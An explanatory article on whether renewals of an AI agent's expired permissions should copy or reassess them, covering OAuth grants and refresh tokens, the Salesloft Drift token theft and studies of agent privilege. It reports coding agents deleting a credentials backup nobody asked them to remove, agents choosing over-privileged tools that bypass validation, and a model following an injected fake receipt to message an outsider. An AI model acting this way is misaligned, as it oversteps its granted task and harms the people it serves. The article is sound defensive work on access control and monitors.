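# Renewing an AI agent's expired permissions: what should be checked again

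## Grants, credentials and what expires

A language model only produces text. An AI agent combines one with software that takes actions in other systems, such as filing tickets, querying databases or paying bills. The agent's harness is everything except the model: the instructions, memory, tools and the loop that turns a goal into a series of steps. To read a mailbox or pay an invoice, the agent needs permission from whoever controls the mailbox or bank account, and organisations increasingly give that permission for a limited time.

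A grant is a decision to let a particular agent do particular things for a stated purpose and time. The agent proves that it holds the grant with a credential, such as a token, key or certificate. Expiry is the moment when a grant or credential stops being valid unless someone acts, and renewal means issuing a grant again at or after its expiry. In a copying renewal, the organisation reissues the old permissions without checking the reasons for them, while in a reassessing renewal it decides again which permissions, if any, it can justify now. Copying is quicker, but it can miss what has changed since the first decision. People also say "renewal" when software merely swaps an old credential for a new one. A company that confuses this with renewing a grant may believe that someone regularly reviews its agents' access when nobody has looked at it since the first day.

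### How an agent gets access

A system that receives a request from an agent has to check who is asking (authentication) and whether they are allowed what they ask for (authorization). Authentication relies on the agent's identity, a record that distinguishes this agent from people and from other programs. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate the two checks because they fail differently: an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. In their account, the model proposes a tool call and software outside the model has to allow or refuse it, so the model's choice of a tool does not count as authorization.

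Companies rarely grant permissions one at a time. A role is a bundle of permissions for a job, so everyone with the role "accounts clerk" has the same permissions. A scope is a short label for one kind of access a program can have, such as `email.send`. These labels are convenient for software, but Surapani and colleagues point out that `email.send` leaves out the recipient, the task and the limits on content. Someone who later reads the agent's list of scopes will learn what it can do but very little about why it was given that access.

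Permissions are usually granted on the principle of least privilege, which says that a user or program should hold only the permissions its work requires. This principle is hard to apply to agents even when permissions are first granted. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions its deployers cannot fully predict, but do not answer the question themselves.

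The simplest credential is a static API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it. OAuth, a family of internet standards, provides more controlled access. Booth and colleagues note that it is the primary method of authorizing agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools.

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she would give the printing service her password. The service would then have far more access than it needs, and she could shut it out only by changing the password, which would also shut out every other service that used it. With OAuth, she logs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server issues the printing service an access token,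 a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the photographs. In OAuth's terms, the person is the resource owner, the photo site is the resource server, and the printing service is the client, which is the role an AI agent would take.

Access tokens expire, often quickly. To spare users from logging in again each time, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client uses only to obtain new access tokens and never sends to the photo site. Both kinds of token depend on the user's approval, which is recorded as a grant. The OpenID Foundation (2023), in a specification for managing grants, defines a grant as a set of permissions that the authorization server records and manages, and that a client can query, update, replace or revoke.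 The grant is therefore separate from the tokens and can have its own end date.

### An invented example

Suppose that a wholesaler sets up an agent to handle its supplier invoices. The company, the agent and the people are all invented. On day 0 the company approves a grant of 90 days with six permissions:

- read invoices
- read purchase orders
- draft payments
- release payments up to 5,000 euros
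- edit supplier bank details
- send email outside the company

According to the approval form, the agent's purpose is to match incoming invoices to purchase orders and pay those that agree, and to update the supplier records while the company moves them into a new accounting system. The first four permissions are for matching and paying. The last two are for updating the records, since the agent has to ask suppliers in writing to confirm their account numbers and then enter the corrections. Members of the finance team release any payment above 5,000 euros themselves.

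The form also names Marta Ruiz, who runs accounts payable, as the agent's owner. An owner is the named person who answers for an agent and its access, called a sponsor or custodian in some products. Together, the six permissions and the payment limit form the ceiling, which is the most the agent can be allowed to do at any time under one grant. Its credentials may allow less at a given moment.

### Replacing a credential and renewing a grant

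Suppose also that the agent's access tokens last one hour, as they do in several examples in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026), a draft extension to OAuth. If the agent works around the clock for 90 days, it uses 2,160 access tokens. The first comes from the approval on day 0. The other 2,159 come from refreshes, in which the agent's software presents the refresh token and the authorization server returns a new access token without involving Ruiz.

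At each refresh, Hardt's 2012 rules require the server to authenticate the client if the client has its own credentials, confirm that it issued the refresh token to that client, and validate the token. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2026), a draft successor to the 2012 standard, also requires the server to confirm that the corresponding grant is "still active". A grant is active if nobody has ended it and it has not expired. None of the required checks covers whether the wholesaler still needs an agent that can edit bank details.

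Under section 6 of the 2012 standard, a client refreshing a token may request all or part of the scope that the resource owner originally granted, but it must not request anything beyond that. If the client states no scope, the request "is treated as equal to the scope originally granted by the resource owner." The 2026 draft keeps the same wording. The server's own policy may still lead it to issue a token with less scope than the client requested.

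Requesting an access token with fewer permissions does not shrink the grant either. If the server issues a new refresh token, the standard requires it to have exactly the same scope as the old one. The wholesaler's agent could work all morning with an access token that covers only reading invoices, then refresh at noon without stating a scope, in effect asking for all six permissions again. Narrowing changes the grant itself, by renewing it with fewer permissions, smaller limits, fewer resources or a shorter term than before.

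Servers do not all apply the rule in the same way. In a February 2024 mailing-list exchange preserved in *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior* (Warren, 2024), one participant reported that the identity product Curity carried a reduction in scope made at refresh over to later tokens. Warren asked in reply why one vendor's behaviour should matter to what the specification requires. Parecki proposes a different default, in which a refresh without a stated scope repeats the scope of the previous access token. He describes this as consistent with the OAuth 2.1 draft, though the September 2026 text of that draft still refers to the original grant. A company that relies on refreshes to keep an agent's access small should check how its own server behaves.

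Parecki's proposal also shows that a live token can reveal only part of the grant behind it. In his example, a user approves access to her profile and both read and write access to payments. The server first issues an access token for the profile alone, together with a refresh token that covers everything she approved. To make a payment later, the client uses the refresh token to request `payments:write` and receives an access token that lasts five minutes. This is good security practice, because a thief who steals the profile token gets only the profile. But someone who inspected that token to find out what the client could do would miss the access to payments.

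In *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft from the working group that maintains OAuth, Watson (2026) states that refresh tokens "do not grant authorization or renew authorization". A client uses them to get access tokens within the limits of an existing authorization. The draft has separate terms for how long the client may hold a refresh token without using it and how long the user's authorization has left.

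Refreshing a token restarts the token's time limit but doesn't extend the user's authorization. In Watson's worked example, a user authorizes an application for 10 days, and the server requires the client to exchange its refresh token at least once every 7 days. The client refreshes on day 2, which resets the token to 7 days, while the authorization has 8 left. When the client refreshes again on day 7, the new token lasts only 3 days, because the authorization has 3 days left and no token may outlast it.

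In the example's second branch, the client does nothing until day 8. By then its refresh token has expired and the server refuses it, although the user's authorization is valid for two more days. Watson writes that the client should then begin a new authorization, so the user may have to approve access again only because the client was idle. A grant can also be renewed while the client keeps its existing credential. Watson suggests a settings page where users extend their own grants, after which the server extends the existing refresh tokens.

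A company can still put more demanding checks into the refresh. Parecki notes that a server may refuse any refresh because of current policy, signs of risk or some other factor, and may narrow or revoke the refresh token's scope at any time. With enough effort, a wholesaler could program its server to refuse tokens once the records project had closed. It would first have to decide which facts about the project matter and who supplies them. Those decisions are part of a reassessing renewal, whichever software enforces the result.

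The wholesaler chose its 90-day limit, and another service may set no such limit. The 2012 standard has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire and calls them "typically long-lasting". Watson's draft still allows a server to report an authorization with no fixed end, or to return an arbitrarily large number (its example is ten years in seconds).

### Revocation, access review and approval of one action

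Revocation ends a grant or a credential before it expires. Surapani and colleagues list several occasions for it, including when a task is completed, a workflow is cancelled or a credential leaks. Sometimes a server revokes a grant for reasons unrelated to whether the agent should have it. Under one method in the OAuth 2.1 draft, every refresh produces a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If a thief has copied a token, either the thief or the real client will eventually present an invalid one. The server cannot tell which of them presented it, so it revokes both the current refresh token and the grant. The real client then has to obtain a new grant, even though its reasons for having one haven't changed.

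An access review, also called recertification, checks whether existing permissions should continue. It may happen periodically or after a particular event. It can cover everything that a reassessing renewal covers, but the two differ in practice when nobody responds. If the wholesaler schedules a review for day 45 and Ruiz never opens it, the agent keeps paying invoices unless the company has set its system to cut off unconfirmed access, whereas the agent stops if she ignores the expiry on day 90. How often to hold reviews, and who should hold them, depends on how much checking people can keep up.

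Approval of a single action is the smallest of these decisions. If the agent drafts a payment for a 7,200-euro invoice and someone in the finance team reviews and releases it, the approval covers only that payment. It does not raise the agent's limit of 5,000 euros, and repeated approvals do not extend the grant. Surapani and colleagues want a decision at every tool call, usually by software, which would check among other things that the call falls within the scope somebody delegated to the agent. The wholesaler's agent could pass that check on every call for 90 days. But the check takes the delegated scope as given, so passing it would not settle whether the agent should still be able to edit bank details on day 91.

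## The argument for reassessing instead of copying

On day 90 the wholesaler's grant expires and its invoice agent stops working. Marta Ruiz could restart it within a minute by approving the same six permissions for another 90 days. The argument that she should take longer over it has four premises:

1. The facts at the time of approval are what justify a grant.
2. Some of those facts change before the grant expires.
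3. Copying the grant carries its permissions forward without checking those facts.
4. Checking costs less than the harm it prevents.

Therefore, renewal should reassess a grant instead of copying it. The first three premises are fairly easy to defend. Most of the disagreement is about how much effort reassessment takes, which depends on the agent, the permission and the person who does the checking.

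### What justifies a grant

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial article, gives the classic statement of least privilege. Under this principle, permissions should be limited to what the job requires. On day 0, the wholesaler's agent needs to edit bank details because the company is moving its supplier records. Once the move is over, the same permission is excessive, even though nobody has changed it.

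The same article recommends that a system deny access unless a condition for allowing it is met. Under that rule, an agent whose grant has expired has no access, and anyone who wants to restore it has to give a reason. The earlier approval is some evidence that a good reason exists. But whoever approved the grant for 90 days was also judging roughly how long the need would last and how long the company could accept the risk. Copying the grant adds another 90 days that the original approver may never have considered.

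Some grants don't depend on a particular task. A company might keep an agent on standby for system failures, for example. That job has no completion date, so there is less to check at renewal. In other cases the approver recorded no reasons, and a reviewer has to infer the agent's purpose from a list of scopes. The wholesaler is in a better position because its approval form states what the agent is meant to do.

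### How authority goes stale

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but has become stale, excessive or ambiguous. This can happen when the agent finishes its task, the user changes the instructions, the data becomes more sensitive, or something corrupts the agent's context.

An expiry date catches only some of this, because a token and a task rarely end together. If the wholesaler finishes moving its records on day 40, the agent can go on editing bank details for another 50 days without any reason to do so. If the move overruns to day 110, the agent stops on day 90 while it is still waiting for suppliers to confirm their account numbers. Surapani and colleagues point out that this kind of expiry can force a new authorization without anyone reconstructing its purpose. Ruiz would be under pressure to get the agent running again, and copying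 the old list would be the quickest way.

Reassessing at renewal can't prevent all of this decay. If the move ends on day 40, only a revocation or an earlier access review can remove the permission before day 90. A check on day 90 keeps the 50 unnecessary days from becoming 140.

For this reason, Surapani and colleagues want systems to track the life of the task as well as the life of the token, along with the times of the approval and the last policy check, the stage the work has reached, and how many times the agent has acted. In their example, a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth.

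The claim that some facts change before expiry is modest, though. Surapani and colleagues define authorization decay without estimating how common it is, so Ruiz cannot infer from the concept that her own agent's grant has decayed. She would need to check her records, or at least know how often this kind of access outlasts the need for it.

### What copying skips

Copying the old permissions leaves these facts unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. An approval form can serve as a prescript. But if the form arrives on day 90 with all six boxes already ticked and Ruiz signs it unread, the company has followed the procedure without anyone judging whether the agent still needs the access.

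Repeated copying also hides how old the original judgment is. With three copied renewals, the agent would run until day 360 based on what somebody decided on day 0. The company's records would show an approval from day 270, which an auditor might reasonably mistake for a recent decision.

A defender of copying can reply that another control may already have checked the facts. Perhaps the wholesaler's system removes the permission to edit bank details as soon as the records project closes, and Ruiz reviewed the rest of the list on day 80. The list would then be up to date on day 90, and copying it would do little harm. This is a fair reply for companies that have such controls, but those companies still reassess the permissions, only earlier.

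### The case for copying

The case for copying is strongest when neither the agent nor its task has changed. Suppose the wholesaler had never moved its records and had given the agent only the four permissions for matching and paying invoices. Invoices still arrive every week, the software is the same and Ruiz is still in charge. A thorough reassessment would take time and end with the same four permissions, with reassurance as the only benefit.

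Checking can also interrupt work. If Ruiz is on holiday on day 90 and nobody else knows what the agent needs, suppliers go unpaid until she returns. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly noted in 1975 that withdrawing authorization immediately may severely disrupt a user who is in the middle of something. A reviewer may also remove a permission by mistake, particularly one that the agent uses only at the end of the quarter. Copying avoids both problems, but the company can also avoid the holiday problem by planning ahead. If it begins the check on day 75, it has 15 days to find Ruiz or a substitute.

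A harder problem for reassessment is that a reviewer may approve everything. The company then pays for a review that produces the same list of permissions it could have copied for free. It may even be worse off, because the reviewer's signature makes it look as if somebody checked the permissions. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking for authorization too often tires people and leads them to give broad "remember my approval" grants, so more checking can lead to wider access. They also warn that burdensome governance drives people to create agents outside the official process. Nobody reviews those agents, because the organisation doesn't know they exist.

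Surapani and colleagues still do not recommend copying, because asking too rarely allows stale authority to stay in use. They want organisations to find a balance between asking too often and asking too rarely. Evidence is needed to establish how quickly real reviewers tire, but even an attentive reviewer's time costs money.

### Where the two sides part

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement about cost comes down to. Let *p* be the probability that the facts have changed since the last approval in a way that leaves a permission unjustified. Let *d* be the probability that a check would then find the change and lead someone to remove the permission. *H* is the expected harm from leaving an unjustified permission in place for another term, and *c* is the cost of the check, including any interruptions and mistaken removals. The check is worth making when

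*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that half an hour of Ruiz's time costs 40 euros. An unneeded permission to edit bank details carries a 1-in-1,000 chance per term of a fraud that costs 200,000 euros, so *H* is 200 euros. If there is an even chance that the records project has ended, and Ruiz would act on it four times out of five, the check is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 = 80 euros, twice its cost. If the chance of a change is only 5 percent, the check is worth 8 euros and copying is better. If Ruiz approves whatever appears on her screen, *d* is zero and the check is worth nothing, however large the potential fraud.

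Two people can therefore agree about what justifies a grant and what copying skips, and still disagree about whether to copy. Someone who pictures a stable agent and a bored reviewer will put *p* and *d* close to zero, while someone who pictures a short project, a dangerous permission and a reviewer who knows the work will make both large.

There is some evidence that leftover permissions add to the harm. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model families and found that permissions kept from earlier tasks raised the success rate of later attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points. To estimate *H* from this, a company would also need to estimate how often anyone will attack its agent and how much harm a successful attack would do.

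Using the whole cost of a famous breach can also overstate *H*. The estimate should include only the harm that the check would have prevented, and the breach may have exploited access that any sensible reviewer would have renewed.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

A theft in August 2025 involved both kinds of access. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In a statement carried by CyberScoop, Salesloft said that an intruder had entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment, obtained the OAuth tokens for these connections and used them to access Drift customers' data.

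*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is an advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, which investigated the theft. The group found that the thief exported data from companies' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The thief did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform because the stolen tokens worked. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift. Google later found that the thief had also taken tokens for a separate integration, Drift Email, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

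Kolhe (2026), who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, argues in *AI Security* that the stolen credentials had been forgotten, so the access remained after the business need had ended. If that were true of most of the stolen tokens, routinely asking at renewal whether the access was still needed would have prevented most of the damage. The accounts of two victims suggest that this explanation is only partly right.

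The security company SpyCloud fits Kolhe's description. In *Salesloft Drift Incident*, SpyCloud describes itself as "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift. Yet a Drift token could still reach its Salesforce records, and the theft exposed data about its dealings with its customers. If someone had asked at renewal whether SpyCloud still used Drift, the company would probably have removed the token. But that depends on when SpyCloud stopped being a customer, and it does not give the date. A quarterly check in June, for example, would have missed a contract that ended in July.

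Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, was still using Drift to let website visitors contact it. A reviewer who asked whether Cloudflare needed the chat agent would have renewed its access, leaving a working token for the thief to take. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it over several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the same text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

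A more thorough review might have helped Cloudflare by narrowing the access. The thief appears to have used the stolen credential to list every type of record in the account, and was able to export support cases in bulk. Cloudflare does not say whether the chat agent needed to do either. It later advised other companies to audit outside applications for least privilege and to restrict the network addresses from which those applications can connect. If a reviewer had imposed such limits at an earlier renewal, Cloudflare could have kept its chat agent and the thief might have got less out of the credential. But such a review would have taken far more work than asking whether anyone still used Drift.

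Larsen and colleagues do not say how many of the affected organisations were former customers, like SpyCloud, and how many were current ones, like Cloudflare, so nobody can work out how much of the total harm a check on need would have prevented.

Shorter token lifetimes might not have been enough either. The Hacker News reports that the thief had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, and a standard refresh does not check whether the customer still needs the connection. Customers also could not have been expected to detect the underlying problem when they renewed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the company traced the intrusion to its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, which the intruder used between March and June. Salesloft did not announce that it had detected a security issue in Drift until 20 August.

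Salesloft's announcement urged customers to re-authenticate the connection between Drift and Salesforce, which would invalidate the existing tokens, but gave no indication that anyone had stolen them (Krebs on Security, 2025). Replacing the tokens was a sensible way to shut out a thief, but a customer who followed the instructions would have reconnected Drift without any prompt to reconsider what it could access. After learning of the theft, Cloudflare disconnected all its outside applications from Salesforce, then began reconnecting them one at a time with new secrets and stricter controls. This is much closer to a renewal that reassesses access.

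### Checking in proportion to change

The effort of checking is a good reason not to review every grant in full at every renewal, but a weaker reason to copy grants with no check at all. Copying works best when the agent and its task have not changed, but a company that simply copies has not found out whether they have. To find out, a person or a program has to compare the facts on day 90 with those on day 0, which is already a small reassessment.

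If most grants change little in 90 days, copying will usually give the right answer. That makes it a reasonable bet for an agent that only reads public documentation, but a poor one for an agent with access to bank details if a cheap comparison is available. Suppose that 20 grants like the wholesaler's come up for renewal and the facts behind one of them have changed. At the invented prices above, reviewing all 20 in full costs 800 euros and prevents 160 euros of expected harm. If software can compare the recorded facts with the current ones for one euro per grant, and Ruiz reviews only the grant it flags, the company prevents the same harm for 60 euros. Even if the software missed the change half the time, the company would on average spend 40 euros to prevent 80 euros of harm.

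These savings depend on having a record of the facts to compare. The wholesaler's form mentions the records project, so the wholesaler's system could flag the grant when the project closes. If an approver wrote down only a list of scopes, someone has to reconstruct the reasons for the grant at the first renewal. That will be slow, but later renewals can use what that person wrote.

The effort spent on a renewal should also depend on what the permission allows. Surapani and colleagues observe that looking up public documentation and making an external payment do not need the same scrutiny. They are discussing individual tool calls, but the point applies equally to renewals, because mistakenly renewing the payment permission could cost much more. They also insist that a risk score should never replace certain fixed rules, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the organisation without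 explicit approval. The wholesaler could adopt a fixed rule requiring a named person to approve any renewal of the permission to release payments, even if the software finds no change. That person might notice a change that nobody had thought to record.

With these adjustments, the premise about cost is much easier to defend, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Every renewal should include some check for change, but only permissions whose reasons have changed or whose misuse would be especially harmful need a full review. If the records project has closed by day 90, Ruiz can quickly confirm the permissions to read invoices and purchase orders. She should spend most of her half hour on the permissions to release payments, edit bank details and send email outside the company.

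## Whether the task still needs the access

Before Marta Ruiz can decide about payments, bank details and email, she has to know what work the agent still has to do. An agent needs a permission if it could not otherwise finish the work that the grant's purpose requires during the coming term. If a weaker permission would be enough, the agent needs only the weaker one. Whether it needs a permission therefore depends on the work that remains on day 90, and what it did in the previous 90 days is at most evidence about that work.

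NIST, the US standards institute, similarly asks organisations in its catalogue of security controls to review human users' privileges periodically and to take corrective action if they cannot confirm that the privileges are still needed.

### Past use, convenience and possible use

Recent use of a permission does not show that the task still needs it. The job may have ended, or the agent may have used the permission for something nobody asked it to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a folder of five files, only two of which were rubbish. Three of the agents also deleted an old backup of credentials. Their logs would record a successful use of the permission to delete files, although the task did not require deleting the backup.

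People also keep permissions for convenience. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad token, which gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. But the user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires write access, and a broad token avoids the need to issue another. A company may reasonably decide that this convenience is worth the risk, but it should record that as its reason so that the next reviewer can reconsider it.

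Almost any permission might be useful one day, so a possible use counts as a need only if somebody names the work and gives a reason to expect it during the coming term. Without that requirement, permissions accumulate. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. Some of the unused permissions may have been for rare but necessary work, but a reviewer would still have many to ask about.

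### Hard cases

Suppose an agent helps to close a company's books and uses its permission to post year-end adjustments only on 31 December. A 90-day grant that starts on 1 October expires on 30 December, so the agent does not need the permission during that term. At the 30 December renewal it needs the permission for the next day's work, although the log for the previous 90 days contains no use of it. A reviewer who removed every idle permission would remove this one the day before the agent needs it. Knowing the accounting calendar would lead a reviewer to leave the permission out on 1 October and include it on 30 December.

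An agent may still need an emergency permission that it hasn't used for years. For example, an agent on standby to switch payments to a backup server won't use its permission in a quarter when the main server keeps working. The agent needs to hold the permission if handling a failure is part of its stated purpose, a failure could plausibly happen in the coming term, and nobody could grant the permission quickly enough after one. A reviewer should check the last condition most carefully. If an engineer on call can approve access within ten minutes and the company can manage for an hour without payments, the agent doesn't need the permission between emergencies.

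Parkinson and colleagues propose a general arrangement in which an agent permanently holds a small set of permissions and borrows others for short periods, within limits its owner sets in advance. If the agent keeps borrowing the same permission for legitimate work, the owner considers adding it to the permanent set. The proposal is a concept paper, and it is not yet known how well the arrangement works in practice.

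An agent may use a permission daily even though a weaker one would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three weaker tools and three stronger ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six of the models used a stronger tool in more than 30 percent of the tasks before they had tried all the weaker ones. The rate was below 10 percent for some models and reached 64.9 percent for one small model, Qwen3-8B. Temporary errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in another 35 after trying two weaker tools.

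*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of one of these tasks, in which an agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. One tool makes the change through the normal personnel system, which validates it, notifies people and keeps an audit log. Another writes directly to the employee database and bypasses the validation. If an agent made such changes every day with the database tool, its log would show many successful uses of a permission it did not need. When the researchers labelled each tool with its level of privilege, premature use of the stronger tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models the labels alone mainly delayed the use of those tools until the agent had tried the standard ones. A reviewer who finds heavy use of a strong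 permission should therefore check whether it began after a weaker tool failed.

Sometimes neither of two suitable permissions is weaker than the other. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) compared the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. To read project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent could use either a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations across many more services. Each allows something the other does not, so the better choice depends on whether the company worries more about changes to its data or about how much of it the agent can see.

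In Xu's tests, between 29.8 and 33.3 percent of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had no single smallest set of permissions that was enough to complete them. For tasks built from Google's own groupings of operations, the share was 3.2 percent. Xu generated the tasks from the published tables, so the percentages do not show how often working agents face this problem. When it arises, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the access.

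A company can also test need by taking a permission away. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to instruction files for coding agents, where an attacker may have hidden requests for extra access. The paper's software runs a task once with all the requested permissions, then again from the same starting point with one of them missing. If the results of both runs pass the same tests, the task did not need that permission. In one example, an agent has to rename a function, but its instruction file tells it to upload an archive to an outside server as well. The agent can still rename the function when the connection to that server is blocked.

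The method flagged all 314 malicious files in the researchers' evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 US cents per file. But the result holds only for the task chosen for the test. In an October trial, the permission for year-end adjustments would look unnecessary. If the agent needs one of two permissions and either would be enough, removing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

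### Measuring access that outlasts the need

An agent may need a permission for only part of a task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures unneeded access in "capability-steps". A capability is permission to perform one kind of operation with one tool, and it adds one capability-step for each step at which the agent could use it but doesn't need it.

Their simplest example has three steps. The agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each step requires one capability. The total depends on when the agent receives its capabilities and when it loses them:

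| When the agent holds each capability | Read | Configure | Send | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| From the start of the task to the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| From its first use to the end of the task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only during the step that requires it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three regimes let the agent finish the task, and checking each planned call would reveal no problem with any of them. Under the first regime, three of the six unnecessary capability-steps come from access the agent holds too early, such as permission to send while it is still reading. The other three come from access it keeps after using it for the last time. Granting each capability at its first use removes the early access but leaves all the stale access in place.

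A renewal should focus on removing stale access, meaning permissions the agent will not use again. If the wholesaler's agent will pay invoices next month, it needs permission to do so during the coming term, even though it is only reading invoices this morning. Short-lived access tokens can reduce what it holds until then, but they don't justify renewing a permission it no longer needs.

Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 workflows involving storage, communication and cloud operations. They added a full-access regime, in which the agent holds every capability in its domain throughout. The mean totals were 117.33 capability-steps under full access, 26 when the agent held the task's capabilities from start to finish, 13 when it received each at first use and kept it, and 0 when it held each only for the step that required it. Stale access, which the agent keeps after the task no longer needs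 it, accounted for 13 capability-steps in each of the first three regimes. Of the 117.33 under full access, 91.33 came from capabilities that the workflow never required. A company could therefore greatly reduce the total by granting fewer capabilities at the outset, without reducing stale access.

These averages follow from the workflows' design. Every step requires one new capability and no capability recurs, so a workflow of *n* steps produces *n*(*n* − 1) unnecessary capability-steps if the agent holds every capability throughout, and half as many if it receives each capability at first use. For equal numbers of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps, the averages are 26 and 13. Real work repeats steps, branches and goes wrong, so these figures are not estimates of excess access in an actual company.

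The zero is also a best case, because Yu and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and used an oracle, a list of the capabilities each step requires, to decide when to grant and remove access. They describe the result as an upper bound on what expiry could achieve.

The study also included one live case, in which a small model, Qwen2 7B, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt asked the model to send a second message to an outsider, and the model tried to do so every time. The message went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had ended once the approved message was sent. The model completed its assigned work in all 24 runs. The case shows that removing stale access can stop an attack even when the model follows the malicious request,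 but it covers only one workflow and one injected request, so it cannot show how often that would happen elsewhere.

### Whose word counts as evidence

Ruiz can't know for certain what work remains, so she has to decide whose account of it to accept. The agent's own request is weak evidence, because it may reflect a habit of choosing strong tools or an instruction hidden in an email. A user's approval isn't conclusive either. The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people still give agents too much access, and that they become less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes mistakes. Their decisions therefore partly reflect how well the agent performs, not just what its task requires. The paper also describes a model trained to predict users' choices, which was 94.4 percent accurate when its confidence was high, but such a model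 could reproduce people's tendency to grant too much access.

The text of the task is often a better starting point. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can work out an agent's permissions when somebody assigns the work, because the assignment arrives as machine-readable text. Surapani and colleagues caution that this text can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may call for more than the user intended. The text may also be out of date at renewal. The wholesaler's form will still mention the records project on day 90, even if the project has finished.

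*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools and has explicit rules about whose statements can change the agent's access. Before work starts, someone writes a task contract that lists what the agent may use at first, what else it may request, which events end that extra access, and what it may never do.

In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to two program files. It starts with access to the first file and a test. The contract allows it to request the second file, `src/serialization.py`, but forbids it to read some packaging notes. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO finds the matching rule and grants temporary access for the next step. When it tries to read the notes, PORTICO refuses, whatever reason the agent gives. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws access to the second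 file and rejects any attempt to reuse the old permission.

In PORTICO, the agent's request can select an existing rule but cannot create authority. The agent also cannot end or extend its access by writing that a subtask is complete. That report must come from a trusted source, such as a test that the monitor itself launched, the software that manages the workflow, or a person who has logged in. After a grant closes, the agent can regain access only if a new trusted event justifies it, such as a new phase of the work or a human approval, so repeating the old request is not enough.

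To isolate the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both versions completed all ten test runs within scope, so withdrawing access did not stop the agent from finishing any of the tasks. When the agent later tried to read the same material again, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other version permitted all ten. The completion result is more useful than this difference, which was almost inevitable because the comparison version could not withdraw access.

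In supplementary tests on real code repositories, however, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task contract and model setup, while a version that kept access open for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed access too early, contracts that offered no trusted way to reopen it, and models that did not request access again.

PORTICO also depends on whoever writes the contract. When Santos-Grueiro removed the rule for the second file, the agent could not do legitimate work. When a faulty rule allowed the packaging notes, PORTICO let the agent read them. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

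At the wholesaler, the approval form serves the same purpose as the contract. If the agent asks on day 90 to keep editing bank details, it can point Ruiz to the form's line about the records project. But confirmation that the work is still open has to come from the person who runs the project or from a reliable project record.

### What usage logs can add

Most companies will begin with logs, because their systems already collect them. In AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a service called CloudTrail records activity in a customer's account. A second service, IAM Access Analyzer, compares those records with the permissions each role holds and lists the unused ones. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends this analysis for agents because it replaces guesswork about their permissions with data.

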